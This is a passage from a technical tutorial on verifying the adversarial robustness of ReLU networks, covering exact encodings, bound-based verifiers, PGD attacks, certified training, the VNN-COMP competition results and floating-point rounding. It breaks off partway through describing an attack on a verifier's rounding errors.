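Splitting is easy to follow by hand at ε = 0.4, where neither z₁ nor z₂ can exceed 0.8. If the first unit is off, v₁ = 0, so v₂ would have to be at least 1, which is impossible. This rules out two of the four on/off patterns without splitting on the second unit. If the first unit is on and the second is off, v₁ would have to be at least 1, which is also impossible. If both are on, v₁ + v₂ = 2δ₁, which is at most 0.8 and so falls short of 1. A is therefore empty at radius 0.4.

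Savings of this kind made Reluplex usable on networks far too large for enumeration. Katz and colleagues tested it on 45 prototype networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions, each with five inputs and 300 ReLU units. Splitting about 10% of the units often settled the state of all the others. In a comparison on eight simple queries with a four-hour limit, Reluplex solved all eight. The commercial optimizer Gurobi solved three, and none of the four general-purpose SMT solvers solved more than two.

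They also used Reluplex to check robustness in the ℓ∞ norm at five inputs of one network, with the network's advice at each input as the reference label. At the first input, Reluplex found an adversarial perturbation at radius 0.05 and proved that none exists at 0.025, so the largest safe radius lies between the two. Proof time rose steeply with the radius. At the fifth input, a proof took 6 seconds at radius 0.01 and about four hours at 0.1.

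### The mixed-integer encoding

A mixed-integer linear program consists of linear constraints in which some variables may take only whole-number values. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, used one such variable, a, to record whether a unit is on. Suppose we know that z lies between a lower limit l < 0 and an upper limit u > 0. Then v = ReLU(z) is equivalent to

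- v ≥ 0 and v ≥ z;
- v ≤ u·a;
- v ≤ z − l(1 − a);
- a is 0 or 1.

If a = 1, the last inequality becomes v ≤ z. Together with v ≥ z, it gives v = z, so v ≥ 0 implies z ≥ 0. If a = 0, then v ≤ 0 and v ≥ 0 give v = 0, so v ≥ z implies z ≤ 0. The remaining inequality holds in each case because l ≤ z ≤ u. In the two-unit network at ε = 0.4, the limits are l = −0.8 and u = 0.8 for both units.

The encoding needs one binary variable and a fixed number of inequalities per unit, so its size grows in proportion to the number of units, even though the number of patterns grows exponentially. It requires finite limits l and u, which always exist when the inputs come from a norm ball. For an ℓ∞ ball, all the constraints are linear. With several competing labels, a verifier can solve one program for each label or add binary variables that select the highest competing score.

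Tight limits matter because a unit needs a binary variable only when l < 0 < u. If l ≥ 0, the unit is on throughout the ball, so v = z. If u ≤ 0, it is off throughout, so v = 0. Tjeng and colleagues first compute rough limits with interval arithmetic, then run a slower linear program only for units whose state is still undecided. On an MNIST network trained for robustness, at ε = 0.1 in ℓ∞, their method took an average of 3.5 seconds per image. The average rose to 58 seconds when they computed the limits for all valid images instead of for the ball.

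They reported verifying networks with more than 100,000 ReLU units and finding minimum adversarial perturbations two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex. For one MNIST classifier at ε = 0.1, they found an adversarial perturbation for 4.38% of the test images and certified the rest as robust, which determined the classifier's robust accuracy exactly. Their formulation counts ties as correct.

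Allowing a to take any value between 0 and 1 turns the program into a linear one, whose solutions give an outer approximation of A. Incomplete verifiers use such relaxations, and branch-and-bound methods tighten them by splitting the problem into cases. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) describes complete verifiers as still using mixed-integer programs, SMT solving and branch and bound, with the weights as constants and the unit states as binary variables.

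### Stating the query in VNN-LIB

VNN-LIB is the usual format for writing questions about neural networks so that different solvers can read them. A VNN-LIB file describes the counterexamples to a property, and the network is stored in a separate file, usually in ONNX format.

Suppose the two-unit network has a score Y0 = 1 for the right label and a score Y1 = ReLU(X0 + X1) + ReLU(X0 − X1) for the other label, and that x is the origin. In the style of an example that Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, give for version 1.0 of the format, the query at radius 0.4 is:

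```
(assert (and (<= -0.4 X0) (<= X0 0.4)))
(assert (and (<= -0.4 X1) (<= X1 0.4)))
(assert (<= Y0 Y1))
```

The first two lines describe the ball, and the third requires the wrong label to score at least as high as the right one. The operator comes first, so `(<= Y0 Y1)` means Y0 ≤ Y1, which includes ties. An input that satisfies all three lines belongs to A, and the answer "unsatisfiable" means the classifier is robust. With more than two labels, the last line uses "or" to join one comparison for each wrong label.

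A reader who takes the last assertion for the property to prove will get the answer backwards. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB allowed more serious errors because it had no formal grammar or semantics, and solvers adopted incompatible variants. In December 2025, Daggitt (2025) announced a version with both in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*. Version 2.0 also supports queries about several networks at once and lets users declare a network's number type.

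The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, uses VNN-LIB for its tasks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a scoring rule that gives 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, 0 for an undecided instance and −150 for a wrong answer. The right answer is generally unknown beforehand, so when tools' results conflict, the organizers run the network on the counterexample from the tool that reported a violation. There is no comparably simple evidence for a robustness result.

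### Why no known algorithm is fast on every network

A yes-or-no question is in the class NP if every "yes" has short evidence that a computer can check quickly, meaning in time that grows at most as a power of the problem's size. The NP-complete questions are the hardest in the class, since a fast algorithm for one of them would give a fast algorithm for every question in NP. Katz and colleagues argued that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input to a ReLU network satisfies given linear conditions on the network's inputs and outputs.

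Their proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete question. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "X₁ or X₂ or not X₃", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause. They represent true as 1 and false as 0, and build a small network from the formula:

1. To negate a variable, compute 1 − x.
2. For a clause with entries q₁, q₂ and q₃, compute 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃). This equals 1 if at least one entry is 1, and 0 if all three are 0.
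3. Add the results of all the clauses and require the sum to equal the number of clauses.

If the inputs can only be 0 or 1, the network has a suitable input exactly when the formula has a solution. Real-valued inputs can also fall between 0 and 1, so Katz and colleagues added units meant to force each input close to 0 or 1.

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found that these units exclude no input between 0 and 1, because their output is always in the permitted range. They replaced the units with ones that compute |x − 1/2| − 1/2, which is zero only at 0 and 1. They also fixed a gap in the argument that the question is in NP. Katz and colleagues had used the input itself as the evidence without showing that it can be written with a manageable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use the activation pattern, which identifies a non-empty polytope in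 A. Given the pattern, a linear program quickly finds an input, and that input can always have a short description.

Sälzer and Lange also proved hardness for networks with a single hidden layer, and their construction translates directly into the question of whether A is empty. Take n variables, let x have every coordinate equal to 1/2, and use an ℓ∞ ball of radius 1/2, so that the perturbed coordinates range from 0 to 1. The margin is

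g(δ) = n/2 − (|δ₁| + … + |δₙ|) + the sum of the clause penalties.

The penalty for a clause is ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃), and two ReLU units can compute each absolute value. Since no |δᵢ| exceeds 1/2, g is never negative. It is zero only when every coordinate of x+δ is 0 or 1 and every clause holds. The members of A therefore correspond exactly to the solutions of the formula, so a verifier that could always decide quickly whether A is empty could also solve 3-SAT quickly.

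Every member of A in this example is a tie, but the problem can be hard even without ties or finely tuned weights. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) built networks whose best output exceeds the threshold by a wide margin if the formula has a solution, and falls below it by the same margin if every assignment violates at least a tenth of the clauses. He then added independent random noise to every weight and proved that no sound and complete verifier runs in polynomial expected time on the noisy versions of every original network, unless randomized algorithms can solve all NP problems quickly.

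These hardness results concern the worst case. They imply that a complete verifier will probably need a time limit, because some networks will take too long to verify, and that limiting a network to one hidden layer does not remove this difficulty. They do not show that a typical trained network is hard to verify, as Soltanalian points out. In the MNIST test of Tjeng and colleagues, the solver explored no search nodes for the median image. Sälzer and Lange also show that verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLU units has a fixed limit. The hardness results do not apply to incomplete verifiers, which may leave a query undecided.

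### GeoCert: growing a ball through the polytopes

The encodings above determine whether a ball of one fixed radius contains an adversarial example. Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019) compute the safe radius itself in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, using a geometric algorithm called GeoCert. They prove that when two linear regions of a ReLU network meet along a side, they share the whole side. In general, crossing a side switches exactly one unit on or off.

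GeoCert starts in the region that contains the input and keeps a list of the region's sides, sorted by distance from the input. It repeatedly takes the nearest side from the list and, if the classifier's label is the same beyond that side, adds the sides of the region there. The decision boundary also counts as a side, and when GeoCert reaches it, the distance to it is the safe radius. GeoCert computes each distance with a linear program for ℓ∞ or a quadratic program for ℓ2.

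To see this on the two-unit network, start from the input that the perturbation (−0.3, 0) produces, where both units are off. Measure ℓ2 distances from that point and leave out sides between regions that GeoCert has already explored:

| Step | Nearest side | Distance | Beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the first unit switches on | 0.212 | region with the first unit on |
| 2 | the second unit switches on | 0.212 | region with the second unit on |
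| 3 | the other unit switches on as well | 0.3 | region with both units on |
| 4 | decision boundary δ₁ = 1/2 | 0.8 | stop |

The decision boundary also passes through the regions with one unit on, but there it is 0.919 away from the input, so GeoCert does not need to visit it. The safe radius of this input is 0.8.

If GeoCert stops early, the distance it has reached is still a proven lower bound on the safe radius. Jordan and colleagues improve this bound by adding to each side's distance a further distance that is guaranteed to be safe because the network's rate of change is limited. The search then starts with the bound from Fast-Lip, a fast incomplete verifier, and improves on it.

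GeoCert and the mixed-integer method were compared on 1,000 MNIST images of the digits 1 and 7. On a network with 70 hidden units, both methods gave an average safe radius of 0.175 in ℓ∞, while Fast-Lip could prove only 0.092. GeoCert took 1.5 seconds per image and the mixed-integer method took 0.8. On another network, neither method finished within five minutes, and GeoCert had the larger ℓ2 lower bound on all five reported images, for example 2.251 against 2.0. Part of that gap arose because the mixed-integer solver tried only the radii 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on.

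Exact radii also show how much an attack can overestimate robustness. The smallest adversarial perturbations that GeoCert found were on average 31.6% shorter in ℓ2 than those from the Carlini-Wagner attack, a standard method for finding small ones. The tested networks had at most 70 hidden units, and Jordan and colleagues name larger networks as the main challenge for future work. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, the winning verifier in the 2025 competition, relied mainly on bounds and branch and bound, and used the mixed-integer encoding for smaller networks.

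## Proving the adversarial set empty with bounds, and finding members by attack

Exact methods can take exponential time, so fast verifiers first try to bound the margin. Let L be a number that g(δ) never falls below anywhere in the ball B. If L is positive, no perturbation in B has g(δ) ≤ 0, so A is empty. Evaluating g at any one point of B limits its minimum from the other side:

L ≤ minimum of g over B ≤ g(δ).

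A verifier tries to raise L above zero, and an attack searches for a δ that brings g(δ) down to zero. If neither succeeds, it remains unknown whether the adversarial set is empty.

Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, describe such a method as sound but incomplete, because a property can be true when the bound is too loose to prove it. The two-unit network of the previous section shows how loose different bounds are. Its margin is

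g(δ) = 1 − ReLU(δ₁ + δ₂) − ReLU(δ₁ − δ₂).

At ℓ∞ radius 0.4 the true minimum is 0.2, which g reaches at (0.4, 0), so A is empty.

### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a lower and an upper bound for every value inside the network. The upper bound of a weighted sum uses the upper bound of each input with a positive weight and the lower bound of each input with a negative weight. The lower bound uses the opposite choices. ReLU is nondecreasing, so applying it to the bounds of its input z gives the bounds of its output v.

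In the first layer, a sum with weights w varies by ε‖w‖₁ on either side of its unperturbed value. Both units of the example have two weights of size 1 and an unperturbed value of 0. At ε = 0.4, the calculation is:

1. z₁ and z₂ each lie between −0.8 and 0.8.
2. v₁ and v₂ each lie between 0 and 0.8.
3. g lies between 1 − 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.6 and 1.

The lower bound is negative, so IBP cannot certify this radius. The last step treats v₁ and v₂ as independent, although v₁ reaches 0.8 only at the corner (0.4, 0.4) and v₂ only at (0.4, −0.4). At a general radius ε the bound is 1 − 4ε, which is positive only when ε < 1/4.

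Interval bound propagation (IBP) takes little more computation than running the network, but its error grows with the network's depth, as Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) note in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*.

### The triangle relaxation

Suppose the input z of a ReLU unit lies between l < 0 and u > 0. The graph of ReLU over this range is a bent line from (l, 0) through (0, 0) to (u, u). The smallest convex region that contains it is the triangle with those three corners, which three inequalities describe:

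- v ≥ 0
- v ≥ z
- v ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

Replacing each undecided unit with its triangle turns verification into a linear program. The program allows every combination of values the network can produce, along with some it cannot, so its minimum is at most the true minimum.

In the example, l = −0.8 and u = 0.8, so the third inequality is v ≤ z/2 + 0.4. Adding it for the two units gives

v₁ + v₂ ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 0.8 = δ₁ + 0.8 ≤ 1.2.

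Therefore g ≥ −0.2. This improves on the −0.6 from interval arithmetic, which doesn't account for δ₂ cancelling when we add z₁ and z₂. At radius ε the bound is 1 − 3ε, which certifies radii below 1/3.

The linear program attains a margin of −0.2 at δ = (0.4, 0) by setting v₁ = v₂ = 0.6. In the real network, both units equal 0.4 at that point, so the true margin is 0.2 and the point is not adversarial. The relaxation still proves that three quarters of the square belongs to the safe set S, because it permits a margin of zero or less only where δ₁ ≥ 0.2.

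Wong and Kolter used this relaxation in 2018 to build a convex outer polytope that contains what they call the "adversarial polytope". Locus Lab, the group that published the method, explains that this term means the set of all outputs the network can produce from inputs in the ball. The term can mislead here because the set includes outputs with the correct label, and because A is a set of perturbations rather than outputs. In the example, the right label always scores 1 and the other label's true score ranges from 0 to 0.8. The relaxation raises the upper end of that range to 1.2, which is above the right label's score.

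Locus Lab also tried the linear program on a toy problem with 12 points in the plane and a network with 100 hidden units. The program certified 8 of the points. For three of the other four, the decision boundary crossed the square of permitted perturbations, so no proof was possible. The fourth was visibly safe, but the bound was too loose to prove it. On ordinary networks trained on real data, the group found this relaxation far too loose to be useful by itself.

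Solving a linear program for every image is also slow. Duality, a standard technique from optimization, gives bounds with less computation. Dvijotham and colleagues multiply each of the network's equations by a chosen number and add the result to the quantity they want to bound. A real run of the network satisfies the equations, so the added terms are zero and the bound is valid whichever numbers are chosen. Each variable can then range over its own interval, and the problem splits into small parts with simple solutions.

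For the two-unit network, we can use one multiplier μ for both equations and minimize

1 − ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) + μ(z₁ − δ₁ − δ₂) + μ(z₂ − δ₁ + δ₂),

where z₁ and z₂ range from −0.8 to 0.8 and δ₁ and δ₂ from −0.4 to 0.4, all independently. With μ = 0 the minimum is −0.6, the interval bound. As μ rises to 1/2 the minimum rises to −0.2, the triangle bound, and beyond that it falls again. A program that searches for good multipliers can stop at any time and still have a valid bound. The method also works for activation functions other than ReLU.

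### Linear bounds in the style of CROWN

CROWN is one of the methods behind α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2025 competition. It bounds each undecided unit with one line above the ReLU graph and one below it. The upper line is the top edge of the triangle, u(z − l)/(u − l). The lower line is αz, for any slope α from 0 to 1.

CROWN works backwards from the margin to the input. It replaces v with the upper line if v has a negative weight in the current expression, and with the lower line if the weight is positive. Neither replacement can increase the expression, so the result is a linear function h(δ) that never exceeds g(δ). The dual-norm formula for linear margins gives the minimum of h over a norm ball.

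Both units in the example have negative weights, so CROWN uses the upper line twice:

h(δ) = 1 − (z₁/2 + 0.4) − (z₂/2 + 0.4) = 0.2 − δ₁.

The minimum over the square is −0.2, which equals the triangle bound but doesn't require a linear program. The same steps work for the ℓ2 ball, where each z varies by ε√2. The bound is then 1 − ε(1 + √2), which certifies radii below about 0.414, while the true safe radius is 0.5.

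The slope α matters when a unit has a positive weight. For example, the margin 0.3 + ReLU(z) − z/2 has a minimum of 0.3 when z again ranges from −0.8 to 0.8. With α = 0, the lower bound is 0.3 − z/2, which falls to −0.1 at z = 0.8. With α = 1, it is 0.3 + z/2, which falls to −0.1 at z = −0.8. With α = 1/2, the terms in z cancel and the bound is 0.3.

Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so a verifier can search for the best ones. α-CROWN does this by gradient ascent, according to the tool description in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The calculations run well on graphics processors (GPUs), which can bound many cases at once.

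### Branch and bound

When a bound is too loose, branch and bound divides the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. For a ReLU network, it usually splits an undecided unit into its on and off cases, as Reluplex does. The unit is linear in each case, so the verifier no longer has to use a triangle relaxation for it. A case whose lower bound is positive contains no member of A, so the verifier can discard it.

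For the two-unit network at ε = 0.4, the search runs as follows:

1. Without any split, the bound is −0.2.
2. If the first unit is off, v₁ = 0 and v₂ ≤ 0.8, so g ≥ 0.2. The verifier discards this case.
3. If the first unit is on, the bound is still −0.2. At (0.4, 0.4), the triangle allows v₂ = 0.4 although the real value is 0.
4. The verifier therefore splits the second unit within this case. If it is on, g = 1 − 2δ₁ ≥ 0.2. If it is off, g = 1 − z₁ ≥ 0.2.

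Every remaining case has a lower bound of 0.2, which proves that A is empty. It is also the exact minimum.

| Method | Lower bound on g | Value at ε = 0.4 | Radii it certifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1 − 4ε | −0.6 | below 1/4 |
| Triangle relaxation, or CROWN | 1 − 3ε | −0.2 | below 1/3 |
| Splitting both units | 1 − 2ε | 0.2 | below 1/2 |

Once every unit's state is fixed, g is linear, and a linear program finds its exact minimum. Branch and bound is therefore complete, although k undecided units could require up to 2^k cases. Good bounds reduce the number of cases by ruling some out early.

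Each split also restricts the inputs, and β-CROWN, another part of the winning tool, uses this restriction to tighten the bound. For example, if a case requires z₁ ≤ 0, adding βz₁ with β ≥ 0 to the linear lower bound h does not raise it at any point in that case. The new bound is therefore valid there, and with a good β its minimum over the whole ball may be higher than that of h.

The difficulty of proving a property can depend more on the number of undecided units than on the function the network computes. Ladner and colleagues describe ReluSplitter, a program that rewrites a network so that units that were always on or always off become undecided. The new network computes the same function, but its properties are harder to prove.

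A verifier can also divide the ball itself. Suppose we cut the square of radius 0.4 into five strips, each covering a range of 0.16 in δ₂. On a strip from δ₂ = a to δ₂ = b, the interval limits are v₁ ≤ 0.4 + b and v₂ ≤ 0.4 − a, so g ≥ 0.2 − (b − a) = 0.04. Intervals alone now prove that A is empty. PyRAT, another competition tool, splits inputs this way for smaller networks. Splitting is less practical for images, because halving the range of each of n coordinates produces 2^n pieces.

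### Searching for a member of A

Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for an adversarial perturbation by following the gradient of the training loss, which tends to rise as the right label loses its lead. Locus Lab describes the usual ℓ∞ version, which repeats four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.
2. Change every coordinate by a fixed step size in the direction that increases the loss.
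3. Move any coordinate that has changed by more than ε back to that limit.
4. Move any pixel value outside the valid range back into it.

An attack with 20 iterations and a step size of 2/255 reduced the classifier's accuracy on 50 CIFAR-10 images from 94% to 0% at ε = 8/255.

Suppose the attack runs on the two-unit network with a step size of 0.2 and ε = 0.75, where A is not empty. It starts at (0.1, 0.05), where both units are on and g = 1 − 2δ₁, so only δ₁ affects the margin. The first step moves to (0.3, 0.05) and the second to (0.5, 0.05), where the margin is 0, so the attack has found a member of A. Two more steps would take δ₁ to 0.9, so the attack clips it to 0.75, where the margin is −0.5.

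If the attack instead starts at (−0.3, 0.1), both units are off, so the gradient is zero and the attack never moves. The same happens from every starting point inside the left-hand quarter of the square, so an attack that started only there would always fail, even though A contains the whole bracket-shaped region on the right. Random restarts fix the problem in this example, but they are not guaranteed to work for a large network.

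A failed attack does not prove that the adversarial set is empty. A weak attack can make a poor defence look strong, and Locus Lab lists seven papers from 2016 to 2019 that broke defences by strengthening the attack. SoundnessBench, a benchmark in the verification competition, tests whether verifiers wrongly declare an instance robust when it has a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues explain that some of its instances contain deliberately hidden counterexamples that PGD and similar methods have difficulty finding.

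### What certified and empirical accuracy say together

The true robust accuracy of a network is the share of test images that it classifies correctly and for which A is empty. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on this share because each certificate proves that A is empty, and empirical robust accuracy is an upper bound because no attack can succeed when A is empty.

The figures below are for CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radius 8/255. The first three rows come from the comparison by Melis and colleagues, who computed the empirical figures with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. The last row describes a network from the 2026 competition.

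| Network | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | Upper limit on robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD-CERT | 53.69% | 35.84% | 36.69% |
| Adversarially trained teacher of AD-CERT | 73.55% | about 0% | 41.99% |
| SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% | not reported |
| Seven-layer competition network | 57.19% | 35.49% | 36.83% |

The two measures leave less than one percentage point of uncertainty about AD-CERT's robustness, but far more about its teacher's. The teacher still classified 41.99% of the images correctly under AutoAttack, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, and Melis and colleagues recorded the teacher's certified accuracy as about zero. The teacher may well be more robust than AD-CERT, but nobody has proved it. The teacher is a small network chosen to match the student, so 41.99% is not a limit on what adversarial training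 can achieve.

The upper limit in the last row comes from the verifier itself, which ran out of time on 134 of the 10,000 test images. If the network is robust on all of those, its robust accuracy is 35.49% + 1.34% = 36.83%.

SortNet, by Zhang and colleagues, has the highest certified accuracy of the networks that Melis and colleagues compared at this radius. Its architecture limits how fast the output can change with the input, which makes robustness easier to prove. AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy among the ReLU networks compared.

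### Training networks for proof

Adversarial training runs an attack such as PGD on the training images and trains the network to classify the attacked images correctly. The loss on an attacked image is a lower bound on the worst loss in the ball, because the attack may have missed a worse perturbation. Certified training instead minimizes an upper bound on the worst loss, usually computed with interval arithmetic.

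With two labels and margin m, the standard cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). Suppose an attack on the two-unit network at ε = 0.4 reaches only (0.3, 0), where the margin is 0.4 and the loss is 0.51. The true worst margin is 0.2, with a loss of 0.60. The interval bound on the margin is −0.6, which gives a loss of 1.04. Minimizing the loss computed from the interval bound makes the network more robust and also tightens its intervals, as a later proof requires.

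Training with tighter bounds than interval bounds, such as the triangle relaxation or CROWN, consistently gives worse results. Melis and colleagues cite an explanation by Jovanović and colleagues, who found that tighter relaxations make the training objective less continuous and harder to optimize. However, pure interval training restricts the network so strongly that ordinary accuracy suffers, so recent methods combine an adversarial loss with an interval loss. The combined loss is not guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst loss, but a verifier checks the network after training.

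AD-CERT, the 2026 method of Melis and colleagues, takes its adversarial part from an adversarially trained teacher network. A student network learns from attacked images to reproduce the probabilities that the teacher assigns to the clean versions, while an interval loss keeps the student easy to certify. Lowering the weight of the interval loss raises ordinary accuracy. It also raises certified accuracy at first, but certified accuracy falls sharply if the weight is too low.

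AD-CERT's gain over pure interval training depends strongly on the radius. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, certified accuracy is 65.08% with AD-CERT and 55.99% with pure interval training. At 8/255, the figures are 35.84% and 35.28%, and the student's ordinary accuracy is almost 20 points below its teacher's.

The advantage over other recent methods is smaller still, averaging 0.37 points over the best earlier ReLU result across CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. When Melis and colleagues reran their method for a controlled comparison at 8/255, certified accuracy was 35.60% instead of 35.84%. Ladner and colleagues report that a competition network trained with MTL-IBP, an earlier method that combines the two losses, reaches 66.04% at 2/255. That is higher than AD-CERT's figure, although the training set-ups differ.

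### Variation between training seeds

In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in their random seed, which determines the starting weights and other random choices during training. They stopped training each network at 99.4% test accuracy and ran α,β-CROWN on the same 100 test images, with a limit of five minutes per image.

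| ℓ∞ radius | Mean share certified | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

The standard deviation of ordinary accuracy was only 0.057 points. On a second dataset, where the task is to detect frost in images of the surface of Mars, the standard deviation of the certified share was between 4.9 and 11.8 points, depending on the radius.

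Le and Cao also split the images into two halves to test whether the seeds that produced the most certificates on one half also did so on the other. On MNIST they did, with a correlation of at least 0.96. On the Mars images, the correlation fell as low as 0.31 at some radii. Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers that claim to improve certified robustness, none of which reported confidence intervals. The largest improvement in any of them was 9.85 points, well below the variation on MNIST.

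These experiments do not show that results from certified training vary as much. Le and Cao used ordinary cross-entropy training, which does nothing to make a network easy to verify. They also used radii at which the share of certified images was falling steeply, and the radius of 0.007 is much smaller than the usual 0.1 and 0.3 for certified training on MNIST. Some of the variation may reflect how hard each network was to verify within five minutes rather than how robust it was.

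The finding still gives reason to doubt comparisons based on a difference of half a percentage point and a single training run. It does not affect the certificates, since each one applies to a particular trained network, regardless of the seed used to train it.

### The verification competition

VNN-COMP has compared verification tools every year since 2020. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Related instances are grouped into benchmarks, and the time limits within a benchmark may normally total at most six hours. Every tool runs on rented hardware of equal cost.

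The organizers add up each tool's points for right and wrong answers on a benchmark, then rescale the totals so that the best tool receives 100. A benchmark with 12 instances therefore counts as much as one with 1,080. In the main ("regular") track, the maximum score was 1,600 points in 2025, with 16 benchmarks, and 2,400 in 2026, with 24.

Kaulen and colleagues report results for seven tools in 2025, and Ladner and colleagues for thirteen in 2026:

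| Tool | 2025 score | 2025 solved | 2026 score | 2026 solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,575 | 2,344.0 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 2,278.6 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 2,092 | 1,813.6 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 2,437 | 1,725.5 | 2,637 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,101 | 1,149.5 | 1,991 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,872 | 1,055.5 | 1,776 |
| Bright | – | – | 1,000.5 | 2,048 |
| n2v | – | – | 984.5 | 1,677 |
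| SuperSimple | – | – | 665.3 | 1,551 |
| ACT | – | – | 650.3 | 1,558 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 1,596 | 489.3 | 1,378 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,439 | 450.8 | 559 |
| Agate | – | – | 0 | 254 |

In the 2025 scores, a counterexample counts only if it breaks the property with no tolerance when the organizers rerun it. The organizers also published scores that allow a small tolerance for rounding errors, and the top four places were the same.

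α,β-CROWN won both years. In 2026 it solved about 94% of the 3,373 instances in the regular track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came close behind in its first year. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and it combines linear bounds, branch and bound and several other techniques.

SuperSimple runs a PGD attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops without branching if none of them settles the question. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far below the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs. Part of the gap arises because SuperSimple was run on fewer benchmarks. Even so, simple attacks seem to find most of the counterexamples, while many of the proofs seem to need branch and bound.

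SobolBox, in contrast, searches for the extreme outputs of a network by sampling and optimization. If it finds no violation, it can report that none exists, though its developer acknowledges that this conclusion is unsound. In 2025 the organizers counted 55 of its answers as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample, the most of any tool that year.

The designers of some benchmarks know the right answers in advance, so they can detect a false proof even when no other tool finds a counterexample. One such benchmark encodes 100 random 3-SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable, as ReLU networks, using a construction like the one used to prove that verification is NP-complete. In 2026 the organizers recorded one wrong or unsupported answer for α,β-CROWN, 94 for NeuralSAT, none for Vibecheck and 955 for Agate. Agate's developer attributes its count partly to a late bug in the code that writes counterexamples.

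### How large the networks are

The competition still includes the collision-avoidance networks on which Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex. Each has about 13,000 parameters (trained weights and constants). Some of the original queries took days or never finished, but the competition now limits tools to 116 seconds per query.

The competition's image classifiers for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, but its vision transformers have only about 70,000. Kaulen and colleagues explain that the designers used fewer layers and attention heads to make verification feasible, and set the radius at 1/255.

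The largest network is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values. Only 18 of the 3,373 instances in 2026 use it, so the overall totals are weak evidence of how well tools handle a network of this size. The instances also vary greatly in difficulty, since some allow changes to a single pixel and others to the whole image.

Certifying a complete test set still takes a lot of computation for much smaller networks. Ladner and colleagues describe a test of α,β-CROWN on six convolutional networks trained for certification, with 10,000 images per network and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier left 2,994 of the 60,000 cases undecided, and those timeouts alone took about 35 days of computation. The worst results came from a wide network on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255. Its certified accuracy was 60.28%, but another 14.33% of the images timed out, so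 its true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.61%.

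## Whether the proof holds for the program that runs

The margin g and the adversarial set A are defined using exact real numbers. A deployed network computes a slightly different function because a computer stores a limited number of digits and rounds the result of nearly every operation. The running program therefore has its own adversarial set, which can be nonempty even when A is empty.

### How rounding changes a margin

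A common number format, float32, keeps 24 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2^24 = 16,777,216, but not 16,777,217. Consider the sum

16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216.

In float32, calculating 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 from left to right gives 0, because the first addition rounds back to 16,777,216. Subtracting the large numbers first gives 1, which is correct. Float64, which keeps 53 binary digits, gives 1 in either order.

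Suppose a classifier's margin is this sum minus 0.5. The true margin is 0.5, so the label is correct, but a float32 program that adds from left to right gets −0.5 and outputs another label. The numbers inside an ordinary network are much smaller, so the rounding errors are too. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring float32 numbers are about 0.00000012 apart, so the margin usually has to be very close to zero before rounding can change its sign.

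A network layer adds up hundreds of products in an order set by the software library. Even ten numbers can be added two at a time in more than 34 million ways. According to *TAO* (2025), the order can vary with the software, the hardware and the scheduling of parallel work, so the same network can give different results on the same input.

Rounding also affects the verifier's arithmetic. In the linear example of the first section, the ℓ2 safe radius is 1/√5, or 0.4472 to four places. A certifier that rounded this to 0.45 would certify a ball that contains an adversarial perturbation. Real rounding errors are usually far smaller, but Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, found adversarial perturbations within certified radii. In the easier of two attack settings, their attacks succeeded on more than 50% of attempts against random linear classifiers and up to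 15% against a neural network.

### Certified images that the program gets wrong

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. They first show that borderline inputs exist for almost any continuous network. The minimum margin over the ball around x changes continuously as x moves. If that minimum is positive at one input and negative at another, somewhere between them it is positive but as small as we like. A complete verifier should certify such an input, but even a tiny rounding error can make the program that runs the network fail there.

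Their search has three steps:

1. Darken a certified test image until MIPVerify can only just certify it.
2. Use the verifier to find a perturbed image whose margin is close to the lowest in the ball.
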